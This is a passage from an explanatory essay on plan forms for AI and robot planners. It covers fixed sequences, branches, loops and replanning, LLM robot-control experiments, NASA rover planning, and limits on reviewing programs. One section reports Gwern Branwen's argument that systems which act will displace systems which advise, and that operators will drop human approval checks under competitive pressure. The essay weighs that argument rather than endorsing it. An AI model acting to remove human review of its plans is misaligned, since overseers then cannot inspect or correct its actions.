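Barak and Talgam-Cohen also calculate how much a single look helps in a harsher version of the problem, where overfilling the knapsack forfeits everything. They compare it to a drone that gathers samples on one battery charge and loses them all if the battery runs out. A fixed plan must set the order of the items and when to stop in advance. The full adaptivity gap lies between 2 and 8.47. Allowing one look at the remaining capacity multiplies the best fixed plan's value by at most 1 + ln 2, about 1.69, and some cases come arbitrarily close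 to that. They also show that the full gap is at most the largest factor by which one look can improve the value, multiplied by the largest factor by which all further looks can then improve it. Since the full gap is at least 2, further looks must in some cases improve the value by a factor of at least 2/1.69, about 1.18.

These constants are specific to the knapsack problem. With ten of the toggling lamps, each equally likely to be on or off, a fixed sequence turns them all off with probability 1/1,024, while an executor that can see the lamps always succeeds. The ratio doubles with each added lamp, so this class of tasks has no finite adaptivity gap. The ratio is meaningless in the tiger problem because the best fixed sequence has a negative value. Dean and colleagues add that some problems are inherently adaptive, because the executor can't reach a valid solution without reacting to new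 information.

A reviewer can still use a known gap as a quick screen. If the gap for a task's class is small, a fixed sequence can't do much worse than a plan that uses feedback, and the detailed calculation may be unnecessary. If the gap is large, the reviewer learns little about the particular task, because the gap describes the worst case in the class.

### Tasks that need no branch points

If the executor knows the starting state and every action has exactly one possible result, feedback doesn't help. The planner can predict every reading, so only one side of each branch point can be reached. Deleting the other sides leaves a fixed sequence that does the same thing. Bonet (2006), in *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning*, therefore treats a plan for such a world as a plain sequence of actions. This argument depends on the model being accurate. If the model assumes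 that nobody ever opens the cold store's door, for example, Plan A might be ideal in the model but not in practice.

Fixed sequences can also work when the starting state is unknown. A conformant plan reaches the goal from every starting state and outcome considered possible. Bonet illustrates the idea with the game Mastermind, in which a player tries to discover a secret row of coloured pegs. After each guess, the player learns how many pegs have the right colour in the right place and how many have the right colour in the wrong place. Normally the player uses these answers to choose the next guess, but in static Mastermind the player has to submit all the guesses at the start.

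With three pegs and three colours, numbered 0, 1 and 2, there are 27 possible codes. Bonet gives the guesses 2-0-0, 2-1-0 and 2-2-1, and every code produces a different set of answers to them. For example, the codes 0-1-2 and 0-2-1 give the same answer to the first guess, but on the second guess 0-1-2 has one peg in the right place and 0-2-1 has none. Two guesses are not enough, even for a player who sees the first answer before choosing the second. Seeing each answer before choosing the next guess identifies some codes sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of guesses needed in the worst case.

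In static Mastermind, the player still needs the answers to name the code at the end, but can't use them to decide which questions to ask. Similarly, a doctor might order a full panel of blood tests at once and then choose a treatment based on the results. That plan has one branch point, while ordering the tests one at a time could require many.

A robot can orient machine parts without observing them. Factories often receive parts lying at random angles and need them all to face the same way. In the 1980s the roboticists Michael Erdmann and Matthew Mason showed that a robot could bring a part into a known position without sensors by tilting the part's tray through a planned series of angles, so that the part slid against the walls. Ken Goldberg proved in 1993 that a gripper with two parallel jaws can orient any flat polygonal part with a fixed sequence of squeezes, except for ambiguities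 caused by symmetry in the part's outline.

For example, when a gripper's jaws close with little friction on a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, the rectangle turns until two opposite sides lie flat against them. It settles on its long sides if they started within about 63° of the jaws' direction, and otherwise on its short sides. After one squeeze, the long sides could be either parallel to the jaws or at right angles to them. The gripper then turns 45° and squeezes again. In both cases the long sides start 45° from the jaws, which is less than 63°, so the rectangle settles on its long sides. These three steps are a complete conformant plan for orienting the rectangle, though they don't determine which end is which.

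The squeezes work like the lamp's off switch, bringing parts from many starting angles to one final angle. The plan needs no sensor, but it does need accurate parts and movements. With the 2:1 rectangle, the gripper's turn can be off by up to 18° without affecting the result. If the part is only 10% longer than it is wide, the margin falls below 3°. A larger error can then leave some parts at right angles to the rest, and there is no sensor to detect this.

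## What AI planners lose when they cannot look again

The calculations so far compare the best possible plans of each form. An AI planner may write a much worse plan, in which case looking again also lets it correct its own mistakes. Feedback can therefore help even in a task where nothing unpredictable happens. Robotics researchers have measured this benefit by running the same planner with and without the chance to revise its plan.

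### Robot plans written as code

In two systems from 2022, Code as Policies and ProgPrompt, a language model wrote the robot's plan as a program. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) credits Code as Policies with establishing the approach. Its designers gave the model a list of functions for perception and movement, which the model combined into a program to carry out an instruction. ProgPrompt similarly presented the available actions as Python functions and the nearby objects as lists, along with example tasks in the same format, according to *ModuLoop* (Yoon, Lee and Sim, 2026).

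In both systems, the model wrote a program before the robot moved and was not called again to revise it. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*, therefore put them at the lowest level of a ranking based on how far systems improve their own code. But their programs were not necessarily fixed sequences. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, point out that a generated program can query the world and react to what it finds. It can do this in a loop, but it does not call the model for a new plan.

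Early programs also relied on powerful primitives that people had written. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single function that stacks a set of objects in order. When a program consists of a few calls like that, it is hard to tell how much of its success is due to the model.

### Writing a controller once or ten times

*VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what a replanning loop adds to a program that already has a sensing loop. GPT-5.5 controlled a simulated robot arm by writing a short Python function. At every step, the function reads the current state, including the positions of the joints and relevant objects, and returns new joint targets. Each task lasts 500 steps.

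In the replanning version, the model rewrites the function every 50 steps. Before each rewrite, it receives two camera views, the current positions, its previous code and the actions that code produced. In the write-once version, the model writes one function at the start, and that function controls the arm for all 500 steps.

Naouali and colleagues ran each version once on each of 57 tasks. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, recalculated from the counts with Wilson's method, which they also used.

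| Tasks | Rewritten every 50 steps | Written once |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects | 6 of 10 (31–83%) | 1 of 10 (2–40%) |
| Kitchen | 10 of 30 (19–51%) | 1 of 30 (1–17%) |
| Living room | 4 of 17 (10–47%) | 0 of 17 (0–18%) |
| All | 20 of 57 (24–48%) | 2 of 57 (1–12%) |

Overall, the replanning version succeeded in 35.1% of tasks and the write-once version in 3.5%. Naouali and colleagues call the write-once version open-loop, but its function read the robot's state at every step and could adjust the arm's movements. Both versions had a sensing loop, so the tenfold gap measures only the effect of the replanning loop. The equivalent in the cold store would be comparing plan C with a plan D that calls the planner on a schedule.

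In one episode, rewriting the function helped the robot pick up a chocolate pudding. The first function closed the gripper too high and missed the pudding. The model's next function included a note identifying this error and lowered the hand further, and the robot lifted the pudding. The first function had received accurate positions throughout, but its rule for when to close the gripper was wrong, and more readings would not have corrected it.

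Naouali and colleagues examined how common such recoveries were in 75 pick-and-place episodes with replanning, including some from outside the main comparison. They counted a grasp as failed if the hand was at the object and the gripper had closed, but the object was still on the surface. At least one grasp failed in 55 episodes. The robot later lifted the object in 15 of those (27.3%), typically three rewrites after the miss, and never lifted it in the other 40.

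A write-once function that reads an object's height at every step could include an instruction to open the gripper and try again if the object has not risen. Naouali and colleagues therefore go too far in giving the write-once version a recovery rate of zero "by construction", and they did not measure how often the write-once functions recovered. A better sensing loop might close part of the gap without any planner calls, which matters to anyone choosing a plan form.

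The prompt may also have put the write-once version at a disadvantage. The standard prompt was for only the next phase of the task, about 50 steps of work, and each of its three examples covered a single phase. Naouali and colleagues do not report changing it for the write-once version. If they kept it, some functions may have completed the first phase and then stopped. The 3.5% would then understate what a single program can achieve.

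The experiment was also small. Naouali and colleagues state that the confidence intervals do not overlap in any family of tasks, but in the table they overlap for picking up objects and for the living room. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two success rates are equal. Still, if replanning made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one for picking up objects about 6% of the time, and one at least as large as the living-room gap about 10% of the time. The kitchen and overall results are much stronger evidence.

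The simulator supplied exact object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors. Naouali and colleagues also tried only one interval between rewrites, so it is unclear whether one or two rewrites would have produced most of the improvement or whether twenty would have produced much more. Someone who wants to limit planner calls would need to know this.

### Replanning a list of actions

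Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, started from a simpler kind of plan. Their language models wrote fixed sequences of pick-up and put-down actions, with coordinates, for a simulated robot arm that had to place objects in a basket or on a plate while obeying rules about their order. Wang and colleagues tested three models on four kinds of task, with 50 starting layouts for each. Because the original plans had no loops, this experiment compares replanning with having no loop at all.

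Nothing in these tasks moved unless the robot moved it, and the models received the objects' positions, so a perfect planner would have had little use for feedback. But the models were far from perfect, and replanning helped them. One version of the planner returned to the model essentially only when an action failed, for example because a placement would have caused a collision. In all 12 combinations of model and task, this version put every object in the right place more often than the original list did. The average improvement was 21.7 percentage points, and seven of the 12 differences were statistically significant.

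Replanning helped much less with mistakes about order. In a task that involved separating fruit from other objects, it raised GPT-4.1-mini's rate of correct placement from 69% to 96%, but the share of trials in which the robot also obeyed all the rules only rose from 8.3% to 8.9%. An impossible placement makes an action fail, which triggers a new plan, but an action that places an object out of order still succeeds, so it doesn't trigger one. The usefulness of a replanning loop therefore depends on which mistakes its trigger can detect.

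Wang and colleagues also varied how often the planner returned to the model. Of three intervals, the shortest (every two actions) gave the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of those results were statistically significant. But on a task with coloured boxes, Llama 4 Maverick completed only 30.6% of trials when it replanned every two actions, compared with 71.4% with its original list and 79.6% when it replanned after failures.

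This could not happen to an ideal planner, which never does worse for having an extra look. The prompt even allowed the model to keep the rest of its old list if that would complete the task. A real planner may replace a good plan with a worse one, and every planner call is another chance to do so.

Showing the model its previous plan and which actions succeeded raised the completion rate in 21 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 28.2 percentage points across those 21. Without that information, Llama 4 completed none of the coloured-box trials when it replanned every two actions. All three models are now dated, and a stronger planner might write a better plan at the first attempt and gain less from revising it.

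### When a single program does as well

Fu and colleagues had 12 models control a robot, either with a single program or with a series of programs. The seven main tasks included lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and inserting a peg, with 100 trials of each task in each setting. In one setting, the model wrote one program, which ran to the end. In another, the model received the program's printed output and any error messages after it ran, and could write another program that continued from where the robot had stopped. The available functions and quality of perception were the same in both.

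Most models succeeded more often when they had the chance to continue. Adding raw camera images made the results worse than with text alone, but results improved when a second model described in words what had changed between the images. Fu and colleagues suspect that models rarely learn to reason about code and pictures of physical work together, so an extra source of feedback can worsen the performance of a planner that handles it badly.

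Some of these recoveries were from coding errors, such as a program that crashed, which a planner can fix before the robot starts moving. Seven of the paper's authors, all experienced robot programmers, wrote single scripts using the same functions as the models, and tested and revised them until they worked reliably. These scripts succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average.

The best replanning system that Fu and colleagues built, CaP-Agent0, averaged 68.3%. At each turn it collected nine candidate programs and merged them into one. It needed fewer turns than a simpler version without the candidates because the merged programs accounted for more failures in advance. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human scripts on four of the seven tasks. It never inserted the peg, which the human scripts must have done at least sometimes to reach their average.

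The clearest tie was on another task, where a simulated wheeled robot had to find and pick up a soda can on the floor. The human script and CaP-Agent0 each succeeded in 72% of 25 trials, while a program that a model wrote in one attempt succeeded in 32%. When the robot had to fetch a radio from a table instead, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 56% of trials and the human script in 36%. The robot often lost sight of the radio by getting too close, and CaP-Agent0 could move the robot to get a better view.

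A well-tested single program can do as well as a replanning system on some tasks, but the testing takes effort. The human authors needed less than a day for a simple task such as stacking cubes, and two to three weeks for inserting the peg or passing an object between two arms.

A language model can do some of this checking itself. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o to write programs for a real robot arm, which attempted each of five pick-and-place tasks 25 times. Because trial runs could cause collisions, GPT-4o used a checklist to look for possible failures in its programs before the arm moved. Programs written from a single prompt succeeded in 12% to 64% of attempts, depending on the task, while programs that GPT-4o wrote in parts and then reviewed succeeded in 60% to 96%. The experiment didn't test a version that could replan, so it can't measure how much calls to the planner would have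 improved these results.

Training can also improve single programs. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, by rewarding it when its programs worked in simulation. Its success rate at wiping up a spill rose from 30% to 93%, compared with 100% for the human-written script. Its success rate at stacking cubes rose from 4% to 44%, compared with 73% for the human-written script.

Without such training, or a hint from an image, models often leave out sensing that their programs need. In one of the seven tasks, which was to restack some cubes, Fu and colleagues saw no model write code that first checked how the cubes were arranged, and the programs failed as a result. A sensing loop can make that check without calling the planner, so the failure came from what the models wrote, not from a limit on the form of the plan.

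Frequent planner calls do not make up for a weak planner. Chen and colleagues built a system that returns to the planner after every action that changes the world. With the same tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92 of 130 tasks at the first attempt, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna solved 21 of the same 130. They did not test a version that writes its plan only once.

### Will systems that act outcompete systems that advise?

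Karnofsky's tool calculates an action and leaves a person to carry it out. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will replace such tools with agents, for two reasons.

The first is economic. People want results more than advice, and a person who has to approve each step limits how fast a system can work. If human oversight takes up half the time a trading system needs to decide, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. Gwern adds that people become worse at checking a system as they lose practice. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, good human players once improved on the computer's choices, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

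The second reason is that acting can make a system more intelligent, because it lets the system choose what to find out. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip. A system that could only study a collection of random arm movements would probably have no successful grips to learn from. A system that tries its best movement, observes the result and adjusts can improve until it succeeds. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps.

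The replanning experiments support part of the economic argument. A planner that receives new information during a task usually gets more done than the same planner without it, sometimes much more, and users will notice. But these experiments did not compare acting with advising. Nobody approved anything in either version of Naouali and colleagues' system, and the write-once function controlled the arm unsupervised for all 500 steps. A planner could submit each new program to a person for approval before it ran and still benefit from everything it had observed, provided the task allowed time for the review.

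Human checks can make a planner too slow for some tasks. Naouali and colleagues' system wrote about ten programs per task and took about 19 seconds over each, or roughly three minutes in total. If a person also spent one minute checking each program, the task would take about 13 minutes. That delay might be acceptable for putting groceries in a basket, but it would be useless for catching a falling object. An operator whose competitors had dropped the check would be under pressure to drop it too, as Gwern predicts.

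Fu and colleagues' training result supports the argument about intelligence, since their small model became a much better programmer by having its programs run and learning from the outcomes. However, this trial and error took place in a simulator, and the resulting planner wrote better programs in a single attempt. Even if Gwern is right that acting makes planners more capable, it does not follow that a planner must stay in control once the real task begins.

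The short proof needs the condition Gwern attaches to it, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Llama 4's results with the coloured boxes show why, since it would have done far better by leaving its list alone than by revising it every two actions. Before allowing planner calls in a real task, an evaluator can check for this problem by running the planner on that task with and without the calls.

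## Choosing a plan form: fixed lists, branches, loops and programs

A planner can usually write the same behaviour in several forms, and the form affects how much a reviewer can learn before the plan starts. Reviewers mostly want to know how long the plan can run, whether it always stops, and which actions it might take. It also helps to know how many runs, or complete sequences of actions, the plan allows, because a reviewer can read them all if there are only a few.

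### From a fixed list to a general program

A fixed sequence has only one possible run, so a reviewer can read every action in order. It stops after its last step, provided that each step finishes. A step like "wait until the door closes" might never finish in any of the forms below, so it needs a time limit. Fixed sequences can do everything that conformant plans do, such as orienting machine parts, but they can't respond when a forecast turns out to be wrong.

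A tree adds branch points. If the whole plan may contain at most k yes-or-no branch points, it has at most k + 1 runs, because each branch point adds one. If instead each run may pass through at most k branch points, there can be up to 2ᵏ runs. A limit of ten therefore allows at most 11 runs under the first rule and 1,024 under the second. The length of the text is a poor guide to the number of runs, because the two sides of an "if" can rejoin before the next one, so twenty short "if" statements in a row can produce more than a million runs. Still, every tree stops, its longest path gives the maximum length of a run, and all its actions are written in the plan.

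A rule can also restrict the conditions tested at a branch point. Meuleau and Smith suggest thresholds for numerical readings, such as "above 40%" or "at most 40%". With 100 possible battery readings, there are 99 thresholds but more than 10²⁹ ways of sorting the readings into two groups. Thresholds make the planner's search much smaller, and they are easier to review than arbitrary groupings, which could have the rover drive at 41%, 57% and 83% charge but at no other level.

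A loop with a fixed maximum repeats a block of steps at most m times. Plan C, which reads the cold store's thermometer every minute, is a loop of 600 passes. If each pass takes at most s steps, the whole loop takes at most m × s steps, and the limits of nested loops multiply. The plan will stop as long as nothing inside the loop can raise the maximum or reset the counter. But with one yes-or-no reading per pass, there can be 2ᵐ different runs, so the reviewer has to judge the loop's rule instead of checking each run. One way is to show that if the temperature is acceptable at the start of a pass, it will be acceptable at the end.

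Limiting the number of attempts in a loop often reduces a plan's chance of success only slightly. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) allows plans that have no upper limit on their length but reach the goal with probability 1, usually by trying something until it works. Suppose a robot's grip succeeds half the time, independently of earlier attempts. If the plan allows at most ten attempts, they all fail in one run out of 1,024 on average, and the plan can specify what to do then.

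A finite-state controller has a fixed number of modes. The current mode and the latest reading determine the next action and mode. Plan C needs two modes, compressor on and compressor off, and could run for years if it didn't end at 06:00. A controller can be much shorter than a tree, because branches that lead to the same situation can share a mode. In the four-step tiger problem, for example, a controller needs the second check only once.

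If the model of the world is finite, a computer can check whether a controller must stop, even though the controller may have infinitely many runs. Lang and Zanuttini, in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, count configurations, where a configuration is the point that execution has reached together with the value of every variable. A plan of length L with n yes-or-no variables has at most L × 2ⁿ configurations. If a run can return to an earlier configuration, it could repeat the same steps forever. Otherwise, the plan must stop within L × 2ⁿ steps. A plan with 50 lines and 20 variables has at most about 52 million configurations, which a computer can search quickly. With 100 variables, the limit is about 6 × 10³¹, which is too many to check one by one.

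A general program has no fixed limit on its memory or running time. It can carry out any computation, including a search for a better plan. The reviewer can list the functions in the program's text, but may be unable to tell which of them it will call, or with what values.

| Form | Possible runs | Longest run | Always stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 1 | Number of steps | Yes |
| Tree, at most k yes-or-no branch points in total | Up to k + 1 | Longest path | Yes |
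| Tree, at most k yes-or-no branch points along each run | Up to 2ᵏ | Longest path | Yes |
| Loop of at most m passes, one yes-or-no reading in each | Up to 2ᵐ | m × longest pass | Yes |
| Finite-state controller | Can be infinite | May have no limit | A computer can check, given a finite model |
| General program | Can be infinite | No general method | No general method |

### Why no checker works for every program

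In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Deciding this is called the halting problem. Suppose we had a checker that was always right. We could then write a new program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite: it runs for ever if the result is "stops", and stops if the result is "runs for ever". When the new program is given its own text, either result is wrong, so the checker can't exist.

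Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, a pharmacy might want to know whether a plan ever unlocks the medicine cabinet. If "unlock the cabinet" is added as the final instruction to any program that can't touch the lock, the new program unlocks the cabinet if and only if the old one stops. A checker that could always answer the pharmacy's question would therefore also solve the halting problem.

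These theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but people routinely prove that particular programs stop. A checker may also return "don't know". A cautious reviewer can reject every plan that gets this result, though that will mean rejecting some harmless ones.

Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop without a maximum or a function that calls itself. These are easy to check. Restrictions on form are useful because a simple rule about the text can guarantee something about the behaviour. If every loop has a fixed maximum, no function calls itself, and every primitive finishes, then the plan stops. Nobody has to work out what the plan does to know this, and software can enforce the rule. The contrary program can't be written in such a form, because it has to be able to run for ever.

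Every real computer has a finite memory and so a finite number of possible states. But one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so this doesn't help in practice.

Restricting the planner to fixed sequences doesn't always make planning decidable. Rintanen cites a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that covers tasks with random outcomes the executor can't observe. It shows that no general procedure can decide whether some fixed sequence reaches the goal with at least a given probability, such as 90%. A longer sequence might always do better, and the planner has no general way to know when to stop looking. Limiting the length of the sequence makes the question decidable.

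### What NASA sends to Mars

Mars rovers are a practical example of these choices, because a rover typically receives commands once a day and then has to operate on its own. In *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (2013, originally 2002), Bresina, Dearden and colleagues put a typical daily plan at about a hundred actions. Each action's duration and power use depend on things like wheel slip, temperature and dust on the solar panels. Plans that ignore this uncertainty tend to fail. By one estimate, the 1997 Pathfinder rover spent 40% to 75% of its time doing nothing because of plan failure.

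One of their examples shows what a branch can add. A rover can approach a target, dig, back up and take spectral images worth 100 points, or it can take a high-resolution photograph worth 10. If it starts at 13:45, a planner that allows for slow, power-hungry driving will choose the photograph, which earns 10 every time. Trying for the spectral images earns 32 on average, but sometimes nothing. With a branch point after the drive, the rover can check how much time and energy it has left and take the photograph instead if necessary.

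Bresina and colleagues suggest placing a branch at the earliest point where a failure can be predicted with reasonable confidence. An earlier system for scheduling telescopes placed branches where the plan was most likely to fail. They point out that this may be too late for a rover, which may no longer have the time or power to do anything else useful.

They also saw value in letting the rover replan for itself, but its computer was slow and mission staff had to approve risky actions in advance. Some responses also need preparation, such as warming up a backup system before it takes over. They therefore wanted plans to cover the important contingencies and leave the rest to replanning.

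According to Meuleau and Smith, NASA required plans at the time to be finite and contain no loops. Loops were of little use because a rover's resources decrease during the plan, so it never returns to the same state, and what it should do depends on how much it has left. (A solar-powered rover can recharge its battery, but the time left in the day still decreases.) Meuleau and Smith also favor a simple plan structure because scientists and operators have to understand and modify the plan, and engineers have limited time to simulate its effects on power, heat and movement. Small plans also use less bandwidth and less storage on the rover, although if size were the only concern, a loop would often be better than a tree.

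NASA's plan language, PLEXIL, allows much more, including branches, loops, concurrent activities and activities that start at particular times or after particular events (PLEXIL, 2021). A plan is a tree of nodes, and each node can have conditions that determine when it starts, ends, repeats or aborts. Given the same sequence of outside events, a plan always does the same thing, so it is a policy. The plan may never stop, because a "While" node can repeat for as long as its condition holds.

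The PLEXIL software includes two simulators and a static checker, which examines a plan without running it. But to allow only bounded plans, a mission would have to add its own rules. These might allow "For" loops with fixed limits and prohibit "While" loops. They would also have to cover repeat conditions, which can create a loop without either keyword, and library calls, which run nodes from an external library.

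The user guide, PLEXIL (2024), mainly describes prototypes, field tests and demonstrations, including an automated drill in the Canadian Arctic and a rover that inspected another rover. Engineers added PLEXIL to the software of the lunar spacecraft LADEE, but the experiment never reached space.

On Mars, NASA used mostly fixed timetables for another two decades. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes the "master sequence" that all earlier rover missions used for daily planning. It fixed the timing and order of activities, naps and heating. Since activities couldn't be moved, operators allowed plenty of time and energy for each one, and a study of the Curiosity rover found that activities used, on average, 28% less than their allowance. When an activity finished early, the rover couldn't use the time saved.

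The Perseverance rover has used an onboard planner since 5 October 2023. Operators now send a set of activities with permitted time windows, dependencies and resource limits, and the rover works out the timetable. If an activity ends early, the rover can start the next one or go to sleep. If one runs long, it can delay or reschedule the others. The operators still choose the activities, but they no longer know exactly when each will happen. This is a sensing loop from the perspective of Earth, because the scheduler's code stays the same during the day, but the loop includes a search.

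Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, note that this rescheduling "creates many branch points". They report 5 to 55 scheduling cycles per Martian day, averaging about 16. Even if each cycle had only two possible results, an average day would allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 timetables, and the busiest day about 3.6 × 10¹⁶.

Nobody could review all of these, so the engineers restricted the scheduler instead. It places activities one at a time and never goes back to move an earlier one. They showed that each part of it has a bounded input, which proved that it always terminates. They replaced a root-finding routine with a table of heating times to guarantee that this part would finish. For much of its other behaviour they had to rely on testing, though a finite number of tests could not cover an unbounded range of situations. They completed 182 test cases and found 59 problems before the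 planner took over, and six more appeared in flight. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the onboard planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 Martian days by December 2025.

That same month, Perseverance became the first rover to drive on another planet along a route planned by generative AI. The plan had a much simpler form than the onboard planner's schedules. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models used orbital images and terrain data to produce a route of fixed waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers checked them on a virtual copy of the rover, verifying more than 500,000 variables. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

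A list of waypoints suits this kind of review because people can compare the whole route with what they know about the ground. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the rover's drivers corrected the route by dividing one part more finely, after ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor. The list doesn't show everything the rover might do, however, because the rover's AutoNav system helps it steer around obstacles between waypoints.

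### The price in planning effort

A limit on branch points makes a plan easier to review but can make it harder to find. Computer scientists measure this difficulty by how much time or memory the hardest cases need as the description of the task gets longer. If the description has length n, the two classes that matter most here are:

- EXPTIME: problems that an algorithm can solve in a time of at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n, such as 2 to the power n².
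- EXPSPACE: problems that an algorithm can solve with that much memory. It may take far longer, because a computer can pass through an enormous number of states without needing more memory.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Every problem in EXPTIME is also in EXPSPACE, since an algorithm can't use more memory than it has time to write to. Researchers generally believe that EXPSPACE is larger.

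Suppose the executor can observe the full state of the world at any time. Deciding whether an unrestricted conditional plan exists is then EXPTIME-complete. Bonet proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete if the plan may have at most k branch points along each run, for some fixed k. This includes k = 0, where the planner has to find a fixed sequence of actions.

A smaller set of permitted plans can be harder to search. A task with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states. If the executor can always observe the state, the planner only has to find a suitable action for each one. If the executor can observe the state only twice, it has to act without checking in between, and each action has to suit every state it might be in. The planner then has to work with sets of states, and the number of possible sets has more than 315,000 digits.

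Bonet's method keeps only the current set of states in memory, which takes about a million bits for this task. At each stage it either chooses an action that is possible in every state, or uses up one branch point and continues from each state separately. The memory needed doubles with every added fact, and the number of steps in the plan can grow much faster.

Rintanen explains how uncertainty and branching each add to the difficulty. The table combines those results with Bonet's. PSPACE means the memory needed is at most a polynomial in n, and 2-EXPTIME means the time needed is at most 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial in n.

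| What the executor can observe | Plan form | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing needed: known start, one result per action | Fixed sequence | PSPACE-complete |
| Everything | Unrestricted branches | EXPTIME-complete |
| Everything | At most k branch points along each run | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Nothing, with an uncertain start or outcomes | Fixed sequence | EXPSPACE-complete |
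| Some things | Unrestricted branches | 2-EXPTIME-complete |

Bonet's hardness proof for k ≥ 1 assumes that branching is an explicit action with its own conditions and effects. Whether the result holds without this assumption was an open question when the paper appeared.

All these results concern the worst case, and many tasks are much easier, but the growth can be a problem even in small tasks. To find the best policy for their rover example, Bresina and colleagues divided time into 420 steps and energy into 200, which gave about 2.7 million states for a handful of actions. The number of states grows exponentially as actions are added, so they considered the method unworkable for a real daily plan.

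Limiting branch points no longer makes the worst case harder if the length of plans is also limited. When no run may be longer than some polynomial in n, finding a conditional plan with any number of branch points is PSPACE-complete. Bonet shows that allowing at most k branch points then puts the problem in classes that PSPACE contains. Anyone who limits branch points should probably limit length too, which is easy in a case like the rover's, where a plan has about a hundred actions.

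Plans meant to run forever are a separate case. In *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*, Rintanen gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to collect a valuable object. It would climb down into a hole it can't get out of, because its goal doesn't cover what happens afterwards. A planner can avoid this by looking for a plan that keeps some condition true indefinitely, or that reaches its goal again and again. Rintanen proves that deciding whether such a plan exists is EXPTIME-complete with full observation and 2-EXPTIME-complete with partial observation. These are the same complexity classes as for reaching a single goal, so planning for a cold store that never closes is in no higher class.

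### Short plans that leave the reasoning until later

A planner can satisfy a limit on length while leaving most of the difficult decisions to the executor. Knowledge-based programs show how. They branch on what the executor knows, and not only on what it has just observed. Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in a second paper called *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, give the example of a machine with three components. The program has two instructions for each component in turn:

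- If you don't know whether it works, test it.
- If you know that it is broken, repair it.

Suppose the executor knows from the start that component 1 works only if 2 and 3 both work, and that at least one of those two is broken. It can deduce that component 1 is broken and repair it without testing it. It then tests component 2. If 2 works, 3 must be broken, so the executor repairs 3 without testing it. If 2 is broken, the executor repairs it and then has to test 3.

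An ordinary plan contains the results of these deductions: "Repair 1 and test 2. If 2 works, repair 3. Otherwise repair 2, test 3, and repair 3 if it is broken." It has two branch points and three runs. The knowledge-based program has six conditions but the same three runs, so a reviewer who counted only conditions would think it was more complicated.

With three components, the ordinary plan is no longer than the program. But Lang and Zanuttini prove that for some tasks, ordinary plans must be exponentially longer. The length of one of their programs grows only polynomially with a number n, but a single run takes 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 steps, which is already about 4.3 billion at n = 5. An ordinary program of similar size would run out of new configurations long before then and have to repeat itself.

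Their proof for programs without loops relies on a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The program reads a logic puzzle encoded in the starting situation, then either finds a solution or establishes that there is none. Solving such puzzles is one of the best-known hard problems in computing. The program can be short because the planner writes it without solving the puzzle, leaving the executor to do so when it evaluates the conditions.

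An executor can evaluate an ordinary condition, such as whether a reading exceeds a number, in time proportional to the condition's length. Evaluating "if you know that…" can be as hard as solving a puzzle of this kind. Knowledge-based programs, which use such conditions, are also harder to review. A reviewer can show that an ordinary plan without loops can fail by producing a single bad run, which is easy to check once found. In a knowledge-based program, even following one run requires working out what the executor would know at every condition. If loops are allowed, checking whether a program works is EXPSPACE-complete, as hard in the worst case as finding a fixed sequence when nothing is observable.

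Plans in ordinary language often contain conditions like "If it is safe to continue, continue." This is one line with one branch point, and a human executor would probably accept it. Lang and Zanuttini's definition of an ordinary plan would exclude it, because it allows a plan to branch only on something just sensed. Following that rule may make the plan much longer, but the planner then has to work out what counts as safe before handing the plan over, and the reviewer can disagree with that judgment.

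## Deciding whether a plan may call the planner again

The executor chooses among actions already in the plan when it reaches a branch point, but a planner call may give it actions that nobody has seen. Suppose a plan for the cold store contains the line "above 10 °C for ten minutes, move the vaccines to the second refrigerator; otherwise continue". The pharmacist can object to either course in the evening. If the line instead says "above 10 °C for ten minutes, ask the planner what to do, and do it", the pharmacist knows when the executor will ask but not what will happen next. The planner might return any instruction the executor is able to carry out, such as moving the vaccines, ordering a new compressor, or running a program that contains further calls.

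A call to a different model raises the same problem, because the pharmacist has not seen that model's answer either. A rule about planner calls therefore has to cover every model whose answers determine what the executor does.

### Why short plans contain planner calls

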